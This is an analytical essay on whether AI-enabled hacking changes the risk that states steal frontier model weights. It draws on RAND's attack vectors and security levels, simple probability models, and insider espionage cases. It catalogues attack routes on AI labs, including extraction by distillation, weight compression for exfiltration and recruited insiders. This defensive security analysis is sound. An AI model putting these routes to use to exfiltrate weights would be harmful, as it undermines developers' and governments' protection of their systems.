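# Do AI cyber advances matter if states steal model weights through insiders and physical access?

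## Model weights and the ways a state could steal them

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. They start out close to random, and training adjusts them using an enormous amount of text and other data until the model's outputs become useful. The finished weights encode nearly everything the model can do, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, therefore have a commercial reason to guard their weights. As models grow more powerful, protecting the weights also becomes a national security concern.

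AI systems have become much better at breaking into computers. People disagree about whether this makes a foreign state more likely to steal model weights. Some argue that a top intelligence service would get the weights through staff or physical access to the machines, so better AI hacking changes little. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of what a thief would have to take, where it is stored, and how they could reach it.

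### What a thief would take, and from where

The standard public study is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. It concentrated on weights because they are the end product of everything expensive in AI development: computing power, data and research. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs but still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A copy is worth stealing because running a model costs so much less than developing one, though these prices are for an older generation of models. The thief also needs the architecture, the layout of the network that the weights fit into, but RAND thought this was harder to keep secret than the weights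 and noted that a thief might infer it from their structure.

A developer can also monitor how customers use a model and refuse some requests, but it has no such control over a stolen copy. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND sequel about protecting research know-how, points out that a stolen training method is useful only to a thief with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, whereas a weight file gives its holder a working system at once.

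RAND puts the size of frontier weights in the terabytes, based on an outside estimate for GPT-4. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes. Transferring that much data takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, and about six months if the connection is throttled to one megabit per second. RAND treats size as a help to the defender because a large transfer is easier to notice or block, and its stricter defences include hardware that caps the rate at which data can leave. Size matters mainly for exfiltration, the step of moving stolen data out of the target's control. It matters less to somebody at the machine, because two terabytes fit on a portable drive. But an engineer who might memorise an architecture cannot memorise the weights, so even a willing employee needs a device or a network connection to take them out.

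Copies exist in more places than one might expect. RAND considered five environments:

- the clusters of chips that train the model
- research systems, where staff adjust and study trained models
- internal deployment, for the developer's own work
- the servers that answer outside users
- on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model itself

Servers that answer users have to stay online, so developers can't use the simplest defence, which is to disconnect them. Unplanned copies of the weights may also remain in backups, old training snapshots and temporary copies that researchers no longer need. RAND's urgent recommendations included gathering all copies onto a few monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access to the weights. Some of its experts thought weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others called such a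 cut unnecessary or unworkable.

### RAND's 38 attack vectors

RAND interviewed 32 experts about how model weights could be stolen. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, six were government information security specialists, and only two specialized in insider threats. From the interviews and published cases, RAND compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights. It included a technique if it found evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts reported uses that had never become public. A real operation would normally chain several of these techniques.

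RAND sorts the vectors into nine categories by technique. The third column below shows how an attacker would carry each one out, which is more helpful for the dispute over AI hacking. RAND itself describes the first four categories as digital; the rest of the column is an interpretation.

| RAND's category | Vectors | Mainly carried out | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Remotely | Exploiting software flaws, including "zero-days" that the maker does not yet know about |
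| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Remotely | Tricking staff out of passwords, guessing them, finding them exposed |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Remotely | Breaking encryption or log-in systems |
| Bypassing the security system | 3 | Remotely | Misconfigured servers, less secure copies |
| AI-specific vectors | 5 | Remotely | Flaws in machine-learning software, reconstructing a model from its answers |
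| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Either remotely or physically | Reaching disconnected networks, wiretaps, reading stray signals from equipment |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Physically | Entering the premises, planting devices, armed break-in |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Either remotely or physically | Suppliers' equipment, borrowed code, vendors with access |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Through people | Bribery, extortion, getting an agent hired, leverage over the organisation |

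Twenty of the 38 vectors fall in remote categories, twelve in physical or human ones, and six in the two mixed rows. These counts don't show which route works best, and RAND's experts had separate opinions on that.

The supply-chain row combines software and hardware attacks, which should be considered separately. In the SolarWinds breach, one of RAND's examples, attackers who had compromised a software supplier affected Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and several US government departments. In another example, from 2024, a project maintainer unknowingly incorporated a malicious backdoor into a common Linux log-in tool. Software attacks like these are remote intrusions that start with a supplier. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that compromising hardware, for example by altering a server before it reaches the data centre, takes physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a sustained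 presence on the ground, while compromising software has a low barrier to entry. Classifying all supply-chain attacks as physical therefore understates what hacking can do.

RAND's list also includes distillation, which means training an imitation on a model's outputs. In September, Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI say China-based companies use distillation against American frontier models. Distillation produces an imitation without obtaining the weights, so it falls outside the question of weight theft.

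RAND stresses that the categories can act as independent paths. An attacker needs only one that works, such as a bribed administrator at a lab that has spent heavily on defending against malicious code, or an unpatched server at a lab that has vetted every administrator. This is a large part of the case for the sceptical argument, since an intelligence service that already has a reliable human route gains little from a second one. But the argument holds only until the first route closes or becomes too risky, because the second then starts to matter.

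### Attackers and defences on one scale

RAND grades attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and defences by security level, from SL1 to SL5. A system at a given security level can probably stop attackers at the same-numbered capacity level. RAND is more cautious about SL5, saying one could "plausibly" claim that such a system stops most top-priority state operations.

| Attackers | People and time | Budget | Matching defence |
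|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | SL1: standard security products, basic controls |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | SL2: good industry practice throughout |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | $1 million | SL3: insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
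| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, a year | $10 million | SL4: hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | SL5: weights on an isolated network except in production use, eight independent layers |

The budgets are upper limits for a single operation. RAND estimated that the top cyber-capable nations could each carry out more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 covers only the handful of operations that matter most to the most capable states. At both levels, the team includes hackers and people experienced in human intelligence and physical operations, and it can draw on state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications. State attackers on RAND's scale therefore already combine the methods that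 the dispute tends to treat as alternatives.

SL2's threat model leaves out insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A developer could therefore meet SL2 in full without any particular protection against its own staff. SL3 is the first level that covers insiders. It includes an insider-threat programme, approval by more than one person for sensitive access, sweeps of the premises for unauthorised devices, and software interfaces that let staff use the weights with less risk of anyone copying them.

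The only insiders OC3 covers are people like disgruntled employees, who have good access but little money or expertise. An employee working for a foreign service can also draw on the service's planners, equipment and patience, and so belongs in OC4 or OC5. The defences against those categories are far more intrusive. SL4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity and bans devices near the weights, and SL5 requires supervision of everyone who enters.

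In 2024 RAND stated that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". It thought the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and put in place, and that developers would probably need help from the national security community. The experts disagreed widely about the top levels. At the extremes, some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

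RAND's position has since shifted for one use. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) sets out a design for SL5 data centres that only run finished models, and says builders could implement it today with proven technologies. The design includes data diodes, which let data through in one direction only. Its drawbacks are limited connectivity, fixed software and tight restrictions on who may come near the machines, and the report recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The design is still a proposal, and the next step is detailed design and prototyping. It would also leave training clusters and research systems, which hold weights too, as they are.

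### Who counts as an insider

Much of the disagreement about AI and weight theft comes from labelling cases differently, so this section defines its terms. An insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or information. A recruited or coerced insider helps a foreign service because of money, belief, attachment or threats, and may not know whom they are serving. A close-access operation needs a person or device physically at or near the target's equipment. Interdiction means intercepting equipment on its way to the buyer in order to alter it. Remote intrusion means breaking into systems over a network, without placing a person or device at the target.

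The breach of the password company LastPass shows a difficulty with these definitions. According to RAND, the attackers exploited an out-of-date media program on an employee's personal computer, installed a tool that recorded keystrokes, and used the captured password to reach sensitive company material. The attack was a remote intrusion throughout, although the employee was an insider in the sense that they had authorised access. Nobody had recruited them, and they did not knowingly help the attackers.

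A theft by an employee and a theft by an outsider who has hijacked an employee's account can look much the same in the company's monitoring systems, since in both an authorised account opens files it has permission to open. RAND notes that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from outsiders who pose as staff or take over their devices. The distinction may therefore hardly matter to defenders, but it matters a great deal for judging what AI changes, because automated hacking could make it easier to hijack an employee's laptop. Counting such a theft as an "insider" case hides this.

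Deception can also make it unclear whether someone was recruited. RAND gives the example of a person who takes money to try out a new demonstration product without knowing that a hostile service is paying. A workable test is whether the person agreed to do something for somebody else. By this test, someone who types a password into a fake log-in page was not recruited, but the paid tester was, even though the story was false.

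### The public record of weight theft

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, identified no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. Weights from Meta's LLaMA and the French developer Mistral had leaked before then, but neither leak was a confirmed theft by a state. It is less certain that the finding still holds in October 2026. RAND's August summary of its data-centre design describes model theft as a growing risk but names no case, which is consistent with there still being no confirmed public case but doesn't prove it.

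The lack of publicly known thefts is weak evidence that none have happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and RAND adds that most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years. An intelligence service that had copied a model's weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the developer might not notice it because its own copy would still be in place.

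## The argument that human and physical access decide the matter

The sceptical argument about AI hacking starts from how much a top state service can do besides hacking. If a developer's networks are hard to break into, the service can look for an employee to bribe, a way into the building, or a server to alter before delivery. As a set of premises, the argument runs:

1. Against well-defended weights, a top state succeeds or fails through people, physical access or altered hardware.
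2. AI-automated intrusion, in which AI systems do most of the technical steps of a remote break-in, barely changes the cost or success of those routes.
3. A top state can use those routes, and will, despite the risk of exposure.

It follows that AI cyber advances barely change whether a developer can defend its weights.

This argument is a reconstruction. Several people who write about AI security defend one or two of its premises, but nobody appears to have published the whole argument. Its conclusion is only about theft by states. Someone could accept it and still expect AI hacking to help criminals steal weights, since criminal gangs lack a state's recruiters, legal cover and access to equipment makers.

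### Who holds which part

Gladstone AI, an American consultancy, comes close to accepting the first premise in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). It calls insider threats "a big problem" at American labs and says that the Chinese Communist Party pressures individuals through family and money. It also warns that a national AI project built from the existing supply chain could have Chinese backdoors deep in its data centres. But Gladstone thinks lab security in general falls far short of what would be needed to stop an attack that a state had prioritised, so it doesn't rule out theft by hacking.

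Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, goes further on the third premise. According to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*, he told a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were already inside both companies and warned that their access would let Beijing take models at any time. He has not backed this personal estimate with a documented case. Security consultant Randy Watt made a similar guess after federal authorities charged an OpenAI employee over an alleged hidden recording device. "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there," he said in Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*.

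Others make the more modest claim that developers cannot fully prevent theft through insiders. In Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, said it is nearly impossible for a company to stop every insider threat. He thought that even catching many of them would require constant cameras and checks at the door. This supports the idea that some risk from staff will always remain, but it doesn't show how large that risk is.

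None of these people compares the human route with remote intrusion or considers whether better AI hacking would change the comparison. The second premise is therefore the least defended of the three, and people who make the sceptical argument tend to assume it.

Several sources treat hacking and insiders as similarly important problems. Participants at a January 2026 workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought many labs were vulnerable to external intrusion, insider threats and undetected compromise. The workshop report adds that even short-lived AI autonomy may lower the cost of sophisticated attacks. A proposal for a national effort to reach SL5, published by the Institute for Progress, covers hardware, software, personnel and facilities. That breadth would make little sense if the proposal assumed that people alone decide the matter.

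The first premise also depends on the weights being well defended. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* that AI labs could barely keep out amateurs, let alone China's Ministry of State Security. More recent reporting suggests that the problem persists. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices described years of internal warnings, including complaints that foreign governments could obtain sensitive information with relative ease. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. One of the newspaper's sources said that in August a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security infrastructure.

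Public commitments also vary: the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) notes that some developers promise to secure their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others make no public promises. A state may have several easy ways to steal weights from a weakly defended lab, in which case neither human access nor hacking decides the outcome. The sceptical argument therefore assumes stronger defences than some labs may have today.

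### What RAND's experts agreed on

The best expert evidence for the argument comes from RAND's interviews with experts, who generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk and deserved significant effort. RAND described this as an emerging point of consensus. It used "insiders" to mean more than bribed employees, since insider threats appear in many of its nine categories of attack.

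RAND also asked its experts how likely a single operation was to succeed with each of the 38 attack vectors. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, and a score of 5 means more than 80%. The table gives the lowest and highest scores in each category for the two kinds of state operation.

| RAND's category | OC4: standard state operations | OC5: top-priority operations |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4–5 | 5 |
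| Compromising existing credentials | 3–5 | 4–5 |
| Undermining the access control system | 2–3 | 2–4 |
| Bypassing the security system | 3–5 | 3–5 |
| AI-specific vectors | 2–5 | 3–5 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 2–4 | 3–5 |
| Unauthorised physical access | 1–4 | 2–5 |
| Supply chain attacks | 3–5 | 4–5 |
| Human intelligence | 3–4 | 5 |

At OC5, RAND gives the top score to all five human-intelligence vectors, from bribery to getting an agent hired, and to all four ways of running unauthorised code, which are ordinary hacking techniques. By these scores, a top state can succeed either way. For standard state operations, the experts rated several hacking techniques above every human one.

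The difference between the two columns gives the sceptic's argument some support. Hacking scores are already high at OC4 and have little room to rise, while the scores for placing an agent on the staff and for using leverage over the whole organisation both rise from 3 to 5. If a developer could stop standard state operations but not top-priority ones, human intelligence operations might well be the reason.

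The scores can't show whether the first premise is true, though. RAND scored attacks on a hypothetical average technology company with defences at SL1, the lowest level, so the scores don't describe well-defended weights. RAND also counted an attack as a success if it moved the thief closer to the weights, even if stealing them would take further attacks. A 5 for bribery therefore doesn't mean that a thief who bribed someone would get the weights four times out of five.

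The experts' opinions also differed most on physical access, supply chains and human intelligence, the routes that matter most to the sceptic. RAND called the responses on these routes "very varied", while those on digital attacks varied little. The experts also disagreed more about powerful attackers than weak ones. Each score is a rough centre of opinion, so the row of 5s for human intelligence may hide wide disagreement.

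A later paper, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts. It lists insiders among the most significant risks of weight theft, and its agenda includes better vetting of staff. Yet vetting is not among the ten priorities that participants rated most important. Confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect weights while a chip is processing them, came fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth. Some authors disclose a conflict of interest because they work for companies that sell AI security services, although the participants did the ranking. The ranking is consistent with the consensus on insiders, since hardware can also prevent an employee from copying the weights, but it suggests that these experts see part of the insider problem as technical.

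### If the routes are separate

A simple model makes it easier to see what the argument depends on. Suppose a state can try two separate routes. Let *h* be the chance that it gets the weights through people, physical access or altered hardware, and *r* the chance that it gets them by remote intrusion. The theft fails only if both routes fail, so if the two are independent, the chance of theft is:

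P = 1 − (1 − h)(1 − r)

Suppose better AI raises *r* from 0.1 to 0.5. These numbers are illustrative, because there is no confirmed public case of weight theft to estimate them from.

| Chance by human and physical routes (h) | Theft when r = 0.1 | Theft when r = 0.5 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.28 |

The increase equals 1 − *h* multiplied by the rise in *r*, because remote intrusion only makes a difference when the other route would have failed. A fivefold improvement in hacking adds four percentage points if *h* is 0.9, in which case the sceptic is right, but 28 points if *h* is 0.3. Someone who thinks these two values are equally likely should expect an average increase of 16 points, which is too much to ignore.

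Even with a high *h*, the conclusion is less secure than the first row suggests, because a developer defending its weights can try to lower *h*. Suppose it spends heavily on vetting, guards and access controls and cuts *h* from 0.9 to 0.3. With weak AI hacking, the chance of theft falls from 0.91 to 0.37, a drop of 54 percentage points. With strong AI hacking, it falls from 0.95 to 0.65, a drop of 30 points. Strong AI hacking therefore adds only 4 points to the risk before the reforms, but it removes almost half of their benefit.

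The sceptic's conclusion could also hold if a top state could already break in remotely nine times out of ten, since AI could then add little whatever the value of *h*. This is consistent with RAND's view in 2024 that nobody could yet protect internet-connected models from the most capable attackers. But the reason would then be the skill of the state's own hackers, and human access wouldn't decide the matter.

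### How high h might be

Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study, argued for a high *h* in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He imagined a lab's chief executive who gives 50 employees full access to read the weights and is 98% confident that each of them wouldn't steal them. The chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98^50, or about 36%, which leaves almost a two-thirds chance of a leak. Nevo doubted that any chief executive really had 50 employees they could trust that much, given what bribery, extortion or ideology might do.

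In his calculation, the risk depends heavily on the number of employees. At the same level of trust, it falls to about 33% with 20 employees and 18% with ten. The calculation also assumes that each person's honesty is independent of everyone else's and that a willing thief can get the weights out.

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) supports *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario of rapid AI progress, and relies partly on anonymous polls of security professionals. Dean assumed that foreign services had compromised about 0.5% of the staff with privileged access to a leading American company's research secrets, a rate he based roughly on spies in the Manhattan Project. He separately estimated that around 1,000 employees at leading labs could interact with model weights. If his rate applied to them, about five would be compromised, and it would be very unlikely that none were. If only 20 people had access,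 the chance that at least one was compromised would be about 10%.

That last figure is probably too low, because a foreign intelligence service would concentrate on those 20 people. Still, the calculated probability ranges from about one in ten to near certainty, depending mainly on how many people can reach the weights, which a developer can control.

Dean expected that the threat from insiders would keep most leading American labs at about SL2 for weight security until 2026, with Google perhaps at SL3. However, he thought the main challenge in reaching the next level was restricting the fast internet connections out of data centres. A spy on the staff may therefore still have to get terabytes of data past a technical barrier.

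The insider argument is stronger for research secrets than for weights. Dean counts a leak of about a kilobyte of important text in a month as serious, and an employee could memorize that much. RAND also points out in its sequel on research know-how that developers can gather weights in one place and secure them, whereas insights are spread across documents, conversations and people. Evidence that spies can easily learn a lab's secrets therefore doesn't show that they can take its models.

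The third premise also affects *h*, because a route that a state won't use cannot succeed. If human and physical routes would work 90% of the time, but the state is willing to try them only half the time, then *h* is 0.45. The rise in hacking ability from the earlier example then adds 22 percentage points to the chance of theft.

It is unclear how much the fear of exposure deters states. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of how attackers might sabotage or secretly corrupt models, notes that states caught hacking American companies face diplomatic consequences and possible retaliation, and that insiders who are caught may be prosecuted under espionage laws. A recruit inside the country is easier to arrest than a hacker abroad. Participants in Gekker and colleagues' exercise ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as their top priority, which makes sense only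 if states can be deterred.

However, RAND asked its experts to factor the attacker's willingness to accept the costs and risks into their scores, and they still gave top-priority operations more than an 80% chance with every human-intelligence technique. The third premise therefore looks fairly plausible for the few targets a state cares about most, but weaker for its more routine operations, where the scores were 3 or 4.

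### If the theft is a chain of steps

The two-route model assumes that each route can deliver the weights by itself. A real theft may instead be a series of steps. The thief has to gain a foothold in the organisation, reach the weights from there, and get them out. The chance of theft is then:

P = chance of a foothold × chance of reaching the weights × chance of getting them out

The second and third chances are conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. If the three chances are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3, the chance of theft is their product, 0.036. If AI leaves the chance of gaining a foothold unchanged but raises the other two to 0.5 each, the chance of theft roughly quadruples to 0.15.

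A recruited employee could provide the foothold in both cases. The theft would then be impossible without an insider, but better AI hacking would still make it four times as likely. The first premise could mean either that a state needs a human or physical route, or that such a route is enough on its own. The sceptical conclusion follows only from the second reading.

The right model depends on what the insider can do. An administrator who can read the weights and plug in a drive may complete all three steps alone, while a recruiter, an office manager or a junior engineer may provide little more than a foothold. Good security makes the first kind of insider rarer. The insider controls in RAND's SL3, such as shared approval for sensitive access, turn a complete route into one step among several. This is a problem for the sceptic, whose first premise applies to well-defended weights, because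 better defences reduce what one insider can achieve without technical help.

Getting the weights out can also become easier for reasons unrelated to recruitment. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examines how a thief might smuggle weights out of a data centre as a separate problem. Smaller files would help the thief whether a person or software had gained access.

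The sceptic's argument is strong when weights are kept under the most extreme defences. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes government sites with armed guards, computers disconnected from outside networks, and zones where nobody may carry a phone or a USB drive. Even advanced software might have no way to send weights out of such a site. AI would then leave the second and third steps almost unchanged, and a state would have to rely on people or altered equipment. But most developers also want to serve customers over the internet, and RAND's experts disagreed sharply about limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights. Some thought such limits were extremely useful and caused legitimate users little inconvenience, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely disrupt normal work.

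### When the routes affect each other

The two-route formula also assumes that the routes succeed or fail independently. But a lab that neglects one kind of security may well neglect others, in which case both routes tend to work at the same labs, and this strengthens the sceptic's argument. In the extreme case, the less likely route works only where the more likely one would have worked anyway, so the chance of theft is the larger of *h* and *r*. If *h* is 0.9, the rise in *r* from 0.1 to 0.5 then leaves the chance of theft at 0.9. If *h* is 0.3, the same rise increases it from 0.3 to 0.5, which is a smaller increase than under independence but still a large one.

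Using one route can also make the other easier, which counts against the second premise. The Cipher Brief's *The Front Line of the AI Race* describes how stolen American personnel, health and credit records could show a foreign service who holds a security clearance, who is in debt and who might give in to pressure. Remote intrusion would then make insiders easier to recruit. If better hacking raised *r* from 0.1 to 0.5 and *h* from 0.3 to 0.4, the chance of theft would rise from 0.37 to 0.70, compared with 0.65 if *h* stayed at 0.3.

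A failed attempt by one route can make the other harder. A lab that discovers a hack may check its staff more carefully, and one that catches a spy may search its networks. An intelligence service that expects this might hold back its hackers to protect a well-placed agent, or hold back the agent to protect its hackers. Its choice would depend on how much it trusted each route, and cheaper AI hacking could change that choice even if the service's ability to recruit people stayed the same.

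## Recruited and coerced staff

The sceptical argument depends on a high *h*, the chance that a state gets the weights without hacking. People who defend a high *h* are mostly thinking of staff. Foreign services have recruited people inside technology companies, and people with authorised access have leaked AI models. But there is no publicly confirmed case of a foreign service recruiting someone who then leaked a model, so the argument has to extrapolate from thefts that only partly resemble weight theft.

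### How recruitment works

Accounts of espionage usually divide recruitment into five stages. An intelligence officer finds people with access to something the service wants, then assesses whether any of them might have a reason to help. Next the officer cultivates one of them, typically through a friendship or a business relationship, and only then asks for something the person shouldn't hand over. If the person agrees, the officer handles them by giving instructions, paying them and keeping the contact secret.

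Most of the recruitment process happens before the target has done anything wrong, so an employer has little to notice. The process is slow, and the target can walk away or report the contact at any stage. Finding candidates is the easiest part to do in bulk. In 2023 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that suspected Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain through professional networking sites. AI could make such searches even easier, as a later section discusses.

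One recruit can also lead to others. The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal and CNN, describes an Oregon resident recruited in 2021 by an operative for China's Ministry of State Security (MSS). The resident reportedly recruited a US Navy employee as a source. Photographs of a list of Chinese-American recruits at a Navy recruiting office reportedly gave the MSS more people to consider recruiting.

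Recruits may not know whom they are working for, as in RAND's example of the paid product tester. According to The Korea Daily, MI5 revealed in September 2026 that a research institution linked to China had funded British academic work on AI and cybersecurity and quietly passed the findings to Chinese intelligence. MI5 suggested that more than 100 researchers may have helped without realising it.

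This kind of deception works best when the request looks innocent. An academic who shares findings with a funder is doing something normal, but an engineer who copies terabytes of weights for an outsider knows it is theft, even if they might mistake the customer for a rival company. An unwitting helper is therefore more likely to provide an introduction, a description of the office or a way onto a laptop than the weights. In the chain model from the previous section, that person supplies a foothold and someone else carries out the harder steps.

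Instead of persuading an existing employee, an intelligence service can get its own agent hired. RAND calls this candidate placement. North Korea has placed remote workers under false identities on a large scale, mostly to earn money. The agent has to be good enough to get the job and then wait for a role with useful access, so placement is slow when few roles offer access to the weights.

RAND's human-intelligence category also includes pressure on the organisation as a whole. RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect if the developer is based in a country whose intelligence services use state power against domestic organisations. Vetting employees does little to stop a government that can give orders to their employer.

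### Why people agree

Money is the most familiar motive, and Saudi Arabia's recruitment inside Twitter is a well-documented example. In 2022 a San Francisco jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, who managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East, of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors presented evidence that a Saudi official gave him a luxury watch, that he then looked up private details of accounts critical of the Saudi government, and that he later received at least $200,000. They also charged a Twitter engineer, Ali Alzabarah, with looking up thousands of accounts for the Saudis. He left for Saudi Arabia before trial, so no court has tested the accusation.

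Abouammo didn't have to break into anything, because his job gave him access to the data. His case fits the sceptic's view that states can steal through insiders without hacking, even from a company with a large engineering staff. But he took email addresses and phone numbers, which, unlike model weights, a person can read off a screen.

Other spies have acted from belief or grievance. Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for well over a decade because she objected to American policy, and took almost no money for it. Edward Lee Howard passed secrets to the Soviet Union after the CIA dismissed him in 1983. An employee at an AI company might similarly believe that no single country should control the most capable models, or might resent how a safety dispute ended. High salaries would do little to remove either motive.

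Attachment has also led people to disclose secrets. In *Sex, secrets and spies*, Scribner (2026) describes Benjamin Bishop, an American defence contractor who pleaded guilty in 2014 to giving classified information to a Chinese woman he was romantically involved with. James Smith, an FBI counterintelligence agent, had a secret 18-year affair with his informant Katrina Leung. A Justice Department investigation found that she had given China classified information without authorisation, although both pleaded guilty only to making false statements.

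Allegations of this kind can also be wrong. Maria Butina admitted conspiring to act as an unregistered Russian agent, but Scribner notes that prosecutors withdrew a claim that she had traded sex for political access. They said they had misread the evidence.

Threats are the hardest motive to measure, because people who are threatened have good reason to stay silent, and those who are arrested have good reason to claim they had no choice. After their arrest, the Oregon man and the operative who recruited him said they had no freedom to refuse the MSS, according to The Korea Daily. That may be true, but the claim also helps their defence. The threat doesn't need to be explicit if the employee has parents or siblings in a country where the service can take away their jobs or passports. Even an employee who is entirely loyal to their company may be vulnerable to this kind of coercion.

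### The allegation about Nvidia's chief executive

The most prominent recent claim about recruiting people through personal attachment remains unproven. In November 2026 The New York Times reported that US authorities suspected the MSS of recruiting Alice Huang, then an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia's chips. Her supposed task was to seek information about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and influence his feelings about selling AI chips to Chinese firms. China denies the allegation. CNN reported that US agencies disagreed about whether she was a formal operative or an ordinary citizen the state had co-opted, and Reuters could not reach her or confirm any link to Chinese intelligence.

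Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him later that month at President Trump's urging. *How the Trump administration determined Jensen Huang is not a national security* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, cites people familiar with the matter as saying the Justice Department had found no evidence that he acted for China or knowingly passed on sensitive technology. The department based this view on investigations of two Nvidia customers, did not formally investigate Huang, and could still change its view. Nvidia's board opened its own independent investigation and said it had no reason to believe company secrets had been compromised.

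He told a Senate committee on 3 December that the relationship had lasted from late 2024 to early 2026 and that he did not believe he had given her sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*. Nobody has established that Nvidia lost any secrets. The allegation concerns a chipmaker's sales and plans rather than model weights, so even if true, it is weak evidence about weight theft.

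### What Linwei Ding took

The case of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who worked on the company's AI data centres, is better documented and closer to the subject. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Trial evidence showed that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Bloomberg Government reported in *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* that prosecutors classed 105 of the documents as trade secrets.

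The documents described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, its networking cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They would help somebody build a place to train models, but contained no trained model. As plain text, 2,000 pages of 3,000 characters each take up about six megabytes, while a trillion weights take up two terabytes, more than 300,000 times as much. Ding's success is therefore better evidence of how poorly a large company may guard its documents against staff than of whether he could have removed a frontier model unnoticed.

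Ding seems to have been looking for a business opportunity. He began seeking work in China in May 2022, the month the uploads started. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, the Chinese startup Rongshu later offered to make him chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan. The Wire China (2026) describes him pitching to investors in Beijing that November at an event run by the investment firm MiraclePlus. A Zhisuan document said the company only needed to copy and upgrade Google's platform and adapt it to China.

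Prosecutors argued that Ding also meant to benefit the Chinese state. He had applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and said he wanted to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure, but he did so in late 2023, months after the uploads. In August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts because the evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports that the judge upheld the trade-secret counts.

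Judge Chhabria sentenced Linwei Ding on 1 September to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding* reports restitution of more than $189,000 and a fine of $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a fine of $2,500. The judge thought the standard sentencing range of zero to six months was too low for what he called a systematic and brazen theft.

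Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him in October.

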